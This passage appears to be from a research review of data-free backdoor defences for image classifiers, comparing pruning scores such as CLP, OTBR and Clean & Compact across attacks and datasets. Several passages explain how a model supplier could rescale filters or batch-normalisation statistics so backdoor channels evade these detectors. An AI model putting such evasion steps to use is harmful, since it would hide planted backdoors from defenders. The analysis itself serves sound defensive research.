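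The poisoning rate matters less. Lin and colleagues used the same 10% as Zheng and colleagues and got very different results. Xu, Liu and colleagues used 5% and found that CLP left 49.02% attack success on BadNets, while Zheng and colleagues found 6.42% at the same rate. The apparent swap of labels does not affect the 5% row, which lies between the other two. In the survey by Dunnett and colleagues, the poisoning rate also had little effect on most methods.

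The two BadNets experiments used different training settings even at the same poisoning rate. Zheng and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and reduced it smoothly over 150 epochs. Xu, Liu and colleagues started at 0.01 and trained for 200 epochs, cutting the rate after epochs 100 and 150. The learning rate sets the size of each training step and how quickly weight decay shrinks weights the network does not use.

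This could change the scores through $\gamma_k$, the scale in batch normalisation, which usually starts at 1 for every channel. With learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and momentum $m$ (which carries part of each step over into the next), weight decay alone multiplies $\gamma_k$ after $n$ steps by roughly

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta\lambda n}{1-m}\right)$$

With typical values of $\lambda=0.0005$ and $m=0.9$, a channel that gets no gradient from the training images would keep about 14% of its original scale after 39,000 steps (about 100 epochs on CIFAR-10) at a constant learning rate of 0.01. At 0.1, it would keep almost nothing. The scores of these little-used channels enter the layer's mean and standard deviation, so the learning rate can move CLP's cut-off even if the backdoor channels stay the same. The same $u$ may therefore have different effects under two training recipes,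 though this calculation does not show whether a larger learning rate helps or hurts CLP.

BackdoorBench's training schedule for WaNet is faulty. The WaNet models in the *TARE* study had the same fault, but CLP still repaired at least half of them, so the fault alone does not explain the failure that Lin and colleagues found.

The studies used different triggers for the blended attack. Lin and colleagues blended a picture of Hello Kitty into each image at 20% strength, while Xu, Liu and colleagues, according to their settings, blended in random Gaussian noise at the same strength. Noise lacks the edges and patches of colour that a cartoon shares with ordinary photographs, so it may be more likely to produce specialised channels that CLP can find. A result from Xu, Liu and colleagues supports this. They used Hello Kitty for the Adap-blend variant, and CLP left 99.62% attack success, almost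 exactly what Lin and colleagues found for the ordinary version. But Adap-blend also gives some triggered training images their correct labels, which may itself make the backdoor harder to prune. To find out how much the picture matters, the ordinary blended attack would have to be tested with both pictures on the same network and with the same training.

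## Which other attacks leave outlier channels and which do not

In the blended attack, the choice of picture seemed to affect whether CLP could remove the backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues, who designed the Grond attack, also tested CLP on seven attacks with much more varied triggers. On CIFAR-10, CLP cut attack success to below 10% for five attacks and left it above 97% for the other two.

### When a backdoor needs extreme channels

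To send an image to the target class, a trigger has to raise that class's score above all the others. Suppose this takes a rise of $M$, and the trigger moves the image by a distance $d$. Suppose also that a network without a backdoor would already raise the target's score by $a$ for each unit of distance in that direction. If the network were linear, training would have to add a sensitivity of

$$\frac{M}{d}-a$$

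Real networks are not linear, but the formula shows which factors matter. A small trigger needs a lot of extra sensitivity because its $d$ is low. A trigger that contains features of the target class has a high $a$ and needs less, because channels that serve the normal task already respond to it in a way that favors that class.

The extra sensitivity must also be concentrated for CLP to find it. If one channel provides all of a layer's extra sensitivity, its score should stand out, but if fifty channels share it equally, perhaps none of their scores will. CLP should therefore work best on backdoors that depend on few channels and have small triggers unlike anything the normal task uses.

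The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, in per cent, with the loss of clean accuracy in points.

| Attack | Property that matters to the score | Attack success before CLP | Attack success after CLP | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBA | Runs through one neuron per layer | 100.00 | 9.57 | 0.03 |
| BPP | Changes the image very little | 99.93 | 1.89 | 0.82 |
| SSDT | Works only on images from chosen source classes | 90.30 | 1.20 | 0.04 |
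| DFST | Training discourages simple trigger features | 100.00 | 3.53 | 2.80 |
| AdvDoor | Faint pattern that pushes images towards the target class | 100.00 | 6.13 | 4.75 |
| Narcissus | Faint pattern built from features of the target class | 99.64 | 97.82 | 0.39 |
| Adap-blend | Trigger is an unreliable cue during training | 99.67 | 99.62 | 0.25 |

### Backdoors that CLP can cut out

DFBA comes closest to the ideal case for CLP. It raises only one channel per layer, so there is no masking. Its neurons also form a chain, so deleting any one of them breaks the path to the output. CLP did this with almost no loss of accuracy, but attack success was still 9.57%, well above the roughly 1% that ordinary errors would produce. Two defences that fine-tune the network with clean images, I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U), left attack success at 100%, probably because clean images almost never activate DFBA's neurons,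 so fine-tuning barely changes them. DFBA's attacker writes the weights directly, and could therefore rescale those neurons so that their scores look normal.

BPP reduces the number of colours, which is hard to see. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that such triggers depend on a few very influential features inside the network because they change the pixels so little. They looked for these features with a method that learns a mask $m$, a number between 0 and 1 for each feature that reaches the final layer:

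$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(h(g(x)\odot m),y\big)-\mathcal L\big(h(g(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)+\lambda|m|\Big]$$

Here $g(x)$ is the feature vector of a clean image $x$ with true class $y$, $h$ is the final layer, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $\mathcal L$ is the classification error and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large masks. The mask keeps the features that lead to the correct class and leaves out those that lead away from it. If a backdoor has strong features of its own, the left-out features produce a very large error.

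The error was large for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP, and CLP removed all three from CIFAR-10 models. The error was smaller for AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend. CLP failed on Narcissus and Adap-blend but worked on AdvDoor, so prominent features predict CLP's success fairly well but not perfectly.

SSDT and DFST show that hiding a backdoor in a network's activations does not hide it in the weights. SSDT's training makes the activations for triggered and normal images more alike. Its backdoor also has to recognise the source class as well as the trigger, so it might be expected to share channels with the normal task. Yet CLP removed it from the CIFAR-10 model and lowered accuracy by only 0.04 points. The network may recognise the class with its ordinary channels and the trigger with separate ones, in which case deleting the separate ones would be enough to remove the backdoor.

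### Triggers made from useful features

Narcissus changes each pixel value by at most 16/255, so its trigger can move a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 3.5, compared with 5.2 for a 3×3 patch. CLP left Narcissus's attack success at 97.82%, so the direction of the change must matter. If only size mattered, Narcissus would need more sensitive channels than the patch does, and CLP prunes the most sensitive channels.

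The usual explanation is that the normal task already requires channels that detect features of the target class. A trigger made of those features can use the same channels, so there is little need for new ones, and a defender who deletes the shared channels also harms the network's performance on the normal task. Xu, Liu and colleagues speculate that something similar explains the strength of Grond's trigger, which they compare to Narcissus's trigger.

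Other pruning methods were also weak against Narcissus, even though they used clean images. Attack success was 96.54% after Fine-Pruning, 94.59% after RNP and 49.18% after ANP, which lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. On BadNets, ANP reduced attack success to 1.06%, while CLP left about half of it. The BadNets model therefore had channels to prune that a better score could identify. CLP's score is probably not the only problem with Narcissus.

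Adap-blend survives for a different reason, since its trigger, a faint picture of Hello Kitty, does not resemble the target class. Some triggered training images keep their correct labels, so a channel that reacts strongly to the trigger alone would cause errors during training. The attack also uses a stronger trigger at test time than in training, which makes $d$ larger, so the weights have to amplify the trigger less. RNP reduced attack success to 1.56%, but accuracy fell from 92.74% to 78.63%, which is consistent with the backdoor and the normal task sharing many channels.

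Correct labels alone do not protect a backdoor from CLP. CLP removed the label-consistent attack, which uses a patch unrelated to the target class as its trigger and distorts images so that the network relies more on the patch. The contrast with Narcissus suggests that the trigger's content matters more than the labels.

A natural picture can also serve as a semantic trigger, one with recognisable content. Xu, Liu and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 image of a car, shrunk to 8×8 pixels. The target class was "automobile", which matches the trigger, in some tests and "aeroplane" in others. The table shows attack success in per cent.

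| Labels of poisoned images | Target class | Before defence | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Automobile | 74.64 | 70.66 | 9.38 |
| Unchanged | Aeroplane | 94.42 | 93.50 | 31.37 |
| Changed | Automobile | 100.00 | 100.00 | 12.17 |
| Changed | Aeroplane | 100.00 | 100.00 | 7.39 |

If sharing explains these results, the shared features do not have to belong to the target class. With "aeroplane" as the target, the network has to learn to classify images with a small pasted car as "aeroplane" and images of ordinary cars as "automobile". Its existing car detectors could help with both.

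This is weak evidence for the explanation, however, because the experiment used a variant of Grond, whose training suppresses channels with outlying scores. CLP changed clean accuracy by at most 0.23 points in the four tests, so it probably deleted very little, and it might have deleted just as little with a meaningless patch. A fair test would use the car picture with ordinary training.

### The same attack on other datasets

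How well CLP removes a backdoor depends on more than the type of attack. Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated four of the attacks on GTSRB, again with ResNet-18, and on ImageNet200 with InceptionNeXt. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after CLP, with the percentage before pruning in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 1.89 (99.93) | 2.29 (99.93) | 2.34 (92.74) |
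| SSDT | 1.20 (90.30) | 19.31 (77.78) | 94.00 (100.00) |
| AdvDoor | 6.13 (100.00) | 66.39 (99.99) | 100.00 (100.00) |
| Narcissus | 97.82 (99.64) | 97.60 (97.18) | 86.37 (81.28) |

CLP removed BPP in all three cases, lowering accuracy on ImageNet200 by 1.3 points. CLP's scores on InceptionNeXt must therefore be somewhat informative, and the network alone cannot explain why SSDT and AdvDoor survived there. SSDT's 94% success rate on ImageNet200 probably means 47 of 50 images, since all of its success rates on that dataset are multiples of 2%, which fits a test on the 50 images of one source class. With so few images the figure is imprecise, but CLP still clearly failed to remove SSDT.

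AdvDoor is the most informative case because it uses the same trigger as Grond, a pattern computed to push images towards the target class. According to the shared-feature explanation, CLP should have failed on AdvDoor everywhere, but it removed the backdoor on CIFAR-10. It also did so for a variant that left the labels of the target-class images unchanged and added a few patterned images to other classes, reducing attack success from 90.78% to 5.84%. Evidently, a trigger that resembles the target class can still create outlier channels.

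The size of the trigger may explain part of the difference. On CIFAR-10, AdvDoor's pattern changed each value by at most 8/255, which moves an image a distance of at most 1.7. On GTSRB the limit was 16/255, which allows a distance of 3.5. On ImageNet200 it was 8/255, but those images have 49 times as many pixels, so the distance can reach 12.2. Attack success after CLP rises in the same order, as expected if larger triggers need less amplification. Narcissus, at 3.5 on CIFAR-10, also fits this trend. However, larger images also lie further from one another, so distances on different datasets are hard to compare.

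The outcome can also depend on the architecture, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested Grond's trigger on CIFAR-10 without the training step that suppresses outliers. They report that CLP could defend a ResNet-18 against this attack, but on InceptionNeXt it left attack success at 96.57%, down from 96.81%. FT-SAM reduced attack success on the same InceptionNeXt model to 2.37% and lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the backdoor was separable from the normal task. CLP lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points, so it may have found few outliers to delete.

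### Is there really nothing separate to cut?

Pruning by TAC succeeded on ten of the twelve known attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the explanation, that such backdoors have no separate channels at all. At least one of Narcissus and Adap-blend has separate channels that CLP missed, unless they were the two attacks on which pruning by TAC did not succeed.

A mathematical model gives a more precise idea of when a backdoor gets a part of its own. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study a single neuron that separates two classes of points:

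$$f(x)=w^\top x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+b$$

The linear part $w$ handles the normal task. The quadratic part can detect a large movement along the direction $u$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The attacker adds a trigger to a small share $\rho$ of one class and gives those points the other class's label. Without poison, training sets $\beta$ to zero. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, poison changes it to approximately

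$$\beta\approx-\rho\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,A^2$$

where $S$ is the distance from each class's centre to the boundary and $A$ is the size of the trigger, both measured in units of the noise within a class. The poison therefore creates a trigger detector that the clean model does not have.

Negative values of $f$ stand for the target class, so the negative $\beta$ pushes triggered points towards it. Deleting the detector would not remove the whole backdoor, because poison also tilts $w$ slightly away from the trigger's direction, which lowers $f$ on triggered points too. The formulas of Seddik and Seddik imply that, when poison is rare enough, the detector accounts for a share $A^2/(A^2+2)$ of the trigger's effect, which is a third for $A=1$ and 93% for $A=5$. In this model, pruning would therefore work well against a strong trigger, but most of a weak trigger's backdoor would be in the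 same weights as the normal task.

A trigger that points towards the target class needs a smaller detector. With $S=1.5$, $A=3$ and a cosine of −0.3 between the trigger and the direction from the target class to the source class, a clean model already sends about 27% of triggered points to the target class, compared with 7% of ordinary ones. By the general formula for $\beta$, the detector is only about a third as strong as for an unrelated trigger of the same size. This supports the shared-feature explanation as a matter of degree, since resemblance to the target class reduces the need for a separate detector but does not necessarily remove it.

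The model has only one neuron, so we can't tell from it whether the detector would stand out from others in its layer. Seddik and Seddik also fix $u$ in advance as the best direction for detecting the trigger. When they trained $u$ along with the rest of the model, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. They did not study pruning.

An experiment on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through pulses over time, seems to support the idea that the backdoor shares neurons with the clean task. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) used a clean-label attack that changes only the timing of the input signals. They tested the activity-based pruning step of Fine-Pruning, without the fine-tuning, on two kinds of network and three datasets, and stopped pruning when clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. Attack success did not change in three of the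 six cases. In the other three it fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points from only three training runs each.

Riaño and colleagues argue that a clean-label attack does not change the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use. But BadNets does not change the weights directly either, and it can still produce specialised channels. The order of training may matter more here, because these networks were trained on the normal task first and on the poisoned examples later. The study did not measure which neurons carried the backdoor, so their explanation is untested.

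Even if the explanation is right, the failure of activity-based pruning is poor evidence that weight-based pruning such as CLP would fail, because a neuron can be active on clean examples and still have unusually large weights. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, the label-consistent attack had a success rate of 93.57% after Fine-Pruning and 0.38% after CLP. For AdvDoor, the rates were 98.69% and 6.13%.

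Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Functional Fusion*, make the strongest claim that a backdoor and useful behaviour can be inseparable. Their attack uses a small add-on module for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The module improves accuracy on ordinary images and contains the backdoor. They first kept only the largest 0.27% of the module's weights, which they call the core, and then kept only the module's other active weights.

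| Parts of the module in use | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.16 | 0.00 |
| Whole module | 91.44 | 100.00 |
| Core only | 91.10 | 100.00 |
| Other active weights only | 86.40 | 1.52 |

Nearly all of the accuracy gain and the whole backdoor depend on the core. But the core contains roughly 6,000 of the module's 2.3 million trainable parameters, so the gain and the backdoor could depend on different weights within it.

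To show that the functions are inseparable, Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained the module for one more pass on triggered images with random labels. Attack success fell to zero, but accuracy also fell to 2.52%, compared with 86.16% for the network without the module. Training on random labels would probably damage a harmless module too, and they report no such comparison. The backdoor also survived the removal of 90% of the module's weights, but this is less impressive than it sounds because 94.49% of its weights were almost zero to begin with. If they pruned the smallest weights first, as is usual, they removed only weights that had almost no effect.

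CLP removes the channels with the largest scores, so the closer comparison is the last row of the table, where the largest weights have been removed. In that row, attack success is 1.52% and accuracy is slightly above that of the original network. Sharing did not prevent the defender from removing the backdoor, but it meant that doing so also removed about five points of accuracy that the module had added.

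## Other scores that need little or no data

CLP deletes channels whose incoming weights are unusually strong, so it misses backdoors that do not produce such channels. Other methods look for different signs of a backdoor. Some also need no images, but most need a few clean ones, which let the defender check whether the normal task depends on a channel before removing it.

### Unlearning random noise

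Lin and colleagues designed OTBR, short for optimal transport-based backdoor repairing, to work from the model alone. The defender generates images of random pixels, gives each one a random label, and trains the network in reverse, so that its error on these pairs goes up:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_r,y_r)}\,\ell(f(x_r;\theta),y_r)$$

After 20 steps with 256 noise images each, the defender compares every neuron's weights with their original values. The neuron's score is its neuron weight change (NWC), the sum of the absolute changes in its weights:

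$$\mathrm{NWC}_k=\lVert\theta_k^{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_k^{\text{original}}\rVert_1$$

OTBR assumes that the neurons that change most during unlearning serve the backdoor. It deletes the top 5% from the original network and discards the unlearned copy.

The deletions remove the backdoor but also lower accuracy on the normal task. The table shows clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent for four attacks on CIFAR-10.

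| Attack | Before defence | Pruning only | Pruned and original models averaged | Full OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 84.98 / 1.56 | 91.30 / 81.13 | 90.11 / 1.08 |
| Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 69.08 / 4.71 | 92.06 / 16.76 | 92.01 / 1.64 |
| LF | 93.19 / 99.28 | 54.15 / 0.83 | 90.97 / 60.40 | 87.68 / 9.69 |
| SSBA | 92.88 / 97.86 | 40.58 / 0.02 | 89.84 / 40.57 | 85.27 / 9.54 |

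Pruning alone left accuracy between 41% and 85%. Against SSBA, it ruined the classifier, so the attack success rate of 0.02% is little evidence that the backdoor was removed. Averaging the pruned weights with the original ones restored most of the accuracy but also much of the backdoor.

OTBR therefore rearranges the pruned model before averaging. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution of mass into another. In each layer, the $n$ surviving neurons start with a mass of $1/n$ each. Every position $j$ in the original layer, including the deleted ones, must receive a share $\beta_j$ proportional to its NWC. The cost $C_{ij}$ of moving mass from neuron $i$ to position $j$ is the squared distance between their weights. The transport plan $T$ solves

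$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jT_{ij}=\frac1n,\qquad\sum_iT_{ij}=\beta_j$$

The new weights at position $j$ are $\frac{1}{\beta_j}\sum_iT_{ij}\theta_i$, a weighted average of the surviving neurons' weights. OTBR then takes the midpoint between these weights and the original ones.

Suppose a layer has neurons A, B, C and D, and pruning deleted D. D accounts for 40% of the weight change and the others for 20% each. A, B and C each start with a third of the mass. If all the neurons are equally far apart, the optimal plan leaves 20% of the mass at each of A, B and C and moves the rest to D. A, B and C keep their weights, and D gets the average of those weights. The final step then averages this result with D's original weights, counting each equally.

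Plain averaging also halves D's original weights, so this cannot be the only reason OTBR works better. OTBR also rearranges the next layer's weights to match, which changes how that layer uses D's output. The distribution of mass matters too. When Lin and colleagues replaced the NWC shares with equal or random ones, the repair became unreliable.

### How well OTBR worked

By the OTBR paper's criterion, OTBR succeeded in all 16 cases and CLP in two. The average attack success rate after OTBR was 5.82% on CIFAR-10, 0.82% on Tiny ImageNet and 3.42% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by 2.97 points on average and by 7.61 points in the worst case, the SSBA attack on CIFAR-10.

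The criterion is generous. If the limits were 5% attack success and a 5-point loss of accuracy, instead of 20% and 10 points, OTBR would succeed in 9 of the 16 cases. It would still be ahead of ANP, the next best with 6, even though ANP used clean images.

OTBR's advantage over CLP mostly disappeared on other architectures. On a plain ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, OTBR left an attack success rate of 8.07% and lowered accuracy by 7.08 points, while CLP left 9.02% and lowered accuracy by only 0.23 points. CLP also did slightly better against the input-aware attack on that network and against LF on VGG19-BN. OTBR was clearly better in only one of the four comparisons, the Trojan attack on VGG19-BN, where it reduced the success rate to 0.11% and CLP barely lowered it.

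With 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the BadNets attack succeeded only 1.23% of the time, so the model had no working backdoor. OTBR still lowered its accuracy from 93.61% to 90.83%. This loss of 2.78 points gives an idea of how much accuracy a clean model would lose to OTBR. It is about two to four times what the clean twins lost to CLP in the *TARE* study.

### Why noise might reveal a backdoor

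Noise images contain no trigger, so it is surprising that unlearning them affects backdoor neurons most. Lin and colleagues base their explanation on earlier work that used clean images. When a backdoored network unlearns clean images, its accuracy falls but its attack success stays high, and the neurons that change most tend to be the same ones as when it unlearns triggered images. Unlearning noise lowers both accuracy and attack success at first, but after more steps accuracy is low and attack success is high, as with clean images. Lin and colleagues infer that unlearning noise and unlearning clean images change the weights in similar ways.

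This argument is incomplete because two networks can reach the same accuracy and attack success through different weight changes. The direct evidence is that the weight changes from noise correlate positively with those from triggered images. Lin and colleagues illustrate this correlation for BadNets and Blended in the last convolutional layer.

The formula for the gradient suggests another reason. For a small step with the stored batch-normalisation statistics held fixed, the change in channel $k$'s filter is proportional to

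$$\frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\hat z_k(i,j)}\,x_{(i,j)}$$

where $x_{(i,j)}$ is the patch of input under the filter. The multiplier in front also appears in CLP's score. The derivative $\partial\ell/\partial\hat z_k$ measures how strongly the channel affects the output, so NWC takes account of the outgoing weights, which CLP ignores. A backdoor channel with a strong path to the target class should change a lot even without a trigger, provided that noise reaches it at all. But so should a channel that strongly supports an ordinary class, which may be why pruning by NWC does so much damage.

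A supplier can manipulate both this score and CLP's. If they multiply a filter by 10, its stored mean by 10 and its stored variance by 100, the network computes the same function, but the filter's gradient is ten times smaller. CLP's score does not change, because it divides by the stored standard deviation. The rescaling of $\gamma_k$ that manipulates CLP's score leaves the filter's gradient unchanged. A supplier could make both changes at once.

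### A failed test on ImageNet

No one seems to have independently repeated the CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet experiments. But in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OTBR on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger images. They used four known attacks on ResNet-50 and two versions of their own attack, DAR, on ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. DAR finds a pattern that already occurs in some natural images, such as a certain kind of corner patch, and changes those images' labels but not their pixels. At test time, the attacker adds the pattern to other images.

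The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, in per cent.

| Attack | Network | After CLP | After OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Blended | ResNet-50 | 87.9 | 99.1 |
| Refool | ResNet-50 | 87.2 | 98.4 |
| WaNet | ResNet-50 | 13.7 | 90.8 |
| DAR, frequency pattern | ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| DAR, corner patch | ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DAR, frequency pattern | ResNet-18 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
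| DAR, corner patch | ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 96.2 |

OTBR failed in all eight cases, including BadNets and WaNet, which it had removed on all three smaller datasets. CLP worked in four. OTBR changed the networks considerably, lowering the BadNets model's accuracy from 76.46% to 60.5%, so the attack did not survive merely because the changes were too small.

The exact accuracies should be read with some caution. For the corner-patch version of DAR on ResNet-50, accuracy is 73.12% before defence and 78.4% after CLP. Pruning is very unlikely to raise accuracy by five points, so Lee and colleagues may have used different test images for the two figures. A difference in test images would not explain attack success rates above 90%.

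The experiment also doesn't show whether OTBR failed because unlearning picked out the wrong neurons or because fusion brought the backdoor back. Testing the pruned model before fusion would settle this. OTBR's 16 successes show that it can work on small images with BackdoorBench's training settings, but there is good reason to doubt that they carry over to larger models.

### Removing directions instead of channels

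*Clean & Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) removes parts of a layer that do not correspond to single channels. According to the conference slides, the method applies a Tucker-2 decomposition to all the weight tensors and uses singular values to judge their sensitivity to a backdoor. This decomposition replaces a convolution with three smaller steps, which mix the input channels into a few combinations, apply spatial filters to them, and mix the results into the output channels. The number of combinations is the rank. Lowering it makes the model smaller, so the method is meant to compress the network and clean it at the same time, without any data.

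In principle, this could expose a backdoor that is spread over many channels. Suppose each of fifty filters is the sum of an ordinary part of length 1 and a copy of the same trigger detector, scaled to length 0.5. If the two parts are at right angles, each filter has a length of about 1.12, so none stands out much. Together, the fifty copies form a single component with a singular value of $0.5\sqrt{50}\approx3.5$. Ordinary features can also form large shared components, so a defender still needs a way to distinguish them from a backdoor.

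Phan and colleagues report that their defence outperforms earlier ones, but an independent comparison was much less favourable. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested data-free defences against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly at a poisoning rate of 5% and by default on PreAct-ResNet18. It also included LPP, a 2025 successor to CLP that also prunes neurons by their sensitivity. Of the four attacks not yet mentioned in this report, CTRL and SIG are clean-label attacks, while FLIP and GCB alter only the training labels. The table gives attack success in per cent.

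| Attack | Before defence | CLP | LPP | Clean & Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.9 | 12.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Blended | 99.4 | 76.3 | 15.9 | 50.7 |
| WaNet | 94.1 | 2.0 | 43.3 | 94.0 |
| BPP | 99.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 86.1 |
| Input-aware | 95.0 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 25.4 |
| SSBA | 97.3 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |
| CTRL | 95.9 | 0.9 | 36.1 | 95.3 |
| SIG | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 34.6 |
| Label-consistent | 98.4 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 30.9 |
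| FLIP | 99.2 | 28.5 | 9.6 | 69.1 |
| GCB | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 100.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 34.6 | 28.8 | 55.3 |
| Accuracy lost (points) | – | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

Clean & Compact had the highest average attack success of the three and also reduced accuracy the most. On WaNet and CTRL it lowered accuracy by half a point or less and left the backdoor intact. On SSBA it removed most of the backdoor, but accuracy fell by 9 points. It weakened SIG, which CLP and LPP barely affected, so singular values may contain some information that CLP's score lacks.

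LPP had a better average than CLP, mainly because it did better on Blended and GCB, but it did much worse on WaNet and CTRL. CLP's results also differ from those in the OTBR paper, where BadNets kept a success rate of 77.50% on the same type of network, so the pre-activation architecture alone cannot explain CLP's failure in that paper.

Xu, Yang and colleagues propose a defence called PRISM, which does not change the network's weights. It compares each prediction with that of a second, trusted model, usually CLIP, an image-text model unrelated to CLP. If CLIP's output gives little support to the predicted class, PRISM uses CLIP's prediction instead. It learns its thresholds from the unlabelled images it receives during use. Average attack success fell to 0.8%, and average accuracy rose from 92.0% to 93.2%.

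CLIP alone classified 86.7% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so CIFAR-10 is an easy dataset for such a check. The second model also introduces weaknesses. When Xu, Yang and colleagues wrote the target class's name on the images, attack success against PRISM rose to 15.6%. The defence in *Cut the Deadwood Out* (2025) also relies on a second model, replacing modules of a suspect language model with modules from another. Both methods therefore use more than the suspect model's weights.

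### Large weights that the normal task does not need

A filter with large weights may serve a backdoor or an important ordinary feature. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, distinguish the two by measuring how much the error on clean images rises when they delete a filter. In backdoored ResNet-18 models, most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters whose deletion caused the same rise in error.

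Their method, MNP, gives each filter a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

$$\min_{m}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell(f_m(x),y)+\lambda\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert_2\,m_k$$

on a small clean set. Here $f_m$ is the masked network. Keeping a large filter is expensive, so its mask stays high only if the clean images need it. This step requires data, even though the norm itself comes from the weights.

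Li, Jiang and Yi assume that training used weight decay or a similar penalty, so that a filter's size reflects its importance to either the normal task or the backdoor. They found that the penalty above could remove simple backdoors such as BadNets and WaNet by itself, but not DFST or LIRA, whose backdoor filters may be small. Their method, MNP, therefore first makes the network unlearn clean images, which shrinks the filters for the normal task and exposes the small backdoor filters. It also identifies filters that can be enlarged with little harm to clean accuracy, and protects the ones it identifies as important.

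CLP removed DFST from the ResNet-18 tested by Xu, Liu and colleagues, even though DFST's filters may have small weights. This may be because CLP multiplies a filter's norm by its batch-normalisation factor, while MNP's penalty uses the raw filter's norm. But the models came from different experiments, so their filters may have differed.

### Comparing stored statistics with clean images

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, by Zheng, Tang and colleagues, who also published CLP that year, bases its pruning score on the means and variances stored in batch normalisation. These reflect all the training images, including the poisoned ones. The defender runs clean images through the network, and if a channel's mean or variance differs from the stored one, that channel may respond to the trigger.

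With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ measured on clean images and $\mu_{\text{BN}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{BN}}$ stored in the model, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, here assumed Gaussian:

$$D=\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{BN}}}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_{\text{BN}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{BN}}^2}-\frac12$$

The score is zero if the two pairs of figures agree. Zheng and colleagues assume that the trigger changes the mean noticeably in backdoor neurons and hardly at all in others, and they state that the method works only when this assumption holds.

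Suppose a channel's output has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and the trigger raises the mean by 5. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 3.25, which gives a score of 0.28. At 1%, the score is only 0.012. If the defender's clean images come from a slightly different source and shift a harmless channel's mean by 0.2, that channel scores 0.02. At low poisoning rates, an ordinary difference between two sets of images can therefore give a harmless channel a higher score than a channel that responds to the trigger. Trigger responses that cover only a small part of a feature map are even harder to detect, because the statistics average over all positions.

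Zheng and colleagues did not test attacks that edit the weights directly. DFBA, for example, adds a backdoor to a clean model, so poisoned images never affect the stored batch-normalization statistics. A supplier who poisoned the training data can also remove the trace from these statistics by replacing the stored mean and variance with clean values and adjusting $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ so that the network still computes the same function. CLP might still detect the channel, because its score depends on the ratio of $\gamma_k$ to the standard deviation, which this edit does not change.

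### Clipping a channel instead of deleting it

Deleting a channel used for both the backdoor and normal classification makes the network less accurate on clean images. Activation caps avoid this by limiting the size of the channel's output. If a channel produces values up to 2 on clean images and 20 on triggered ones, a cap at 2 cuts its output on triggered images by nine-tenths and leaves its output on clean images unchanged. MM-BD and UNIT both use such caps and need clean images to set them.

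In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked at the neurons in one layer of ResNet-18 that contributed most to classifying triggered images. Under eleven attacks, including DFST and Adap-blend, these neurons' outputs were much larger on triggered images than on clean ones. Choosing neurons this way favours such a result, but a clean model given a dummy trigger did not show the same difference.

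UNIT sets a separate cap $c_k$ for each neuron by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell(f_c(x),y)+\alpha\sum_k|c_k|$$

on clean images, where $f_c$ is the network with the caps applied. It checks accuracy after each step, doubling $\alpha$ if the loss of accuracy is within the defender's limit and halving it otherwise. The caps end up as low as that limit allows. Cheng and colleagues used 5% of the clean training data and report better results than seven other defences against 14 attacks. A simpler rule that capped every neuron at the same percentile of its clean outputs did not work well against the more advanced attacks.

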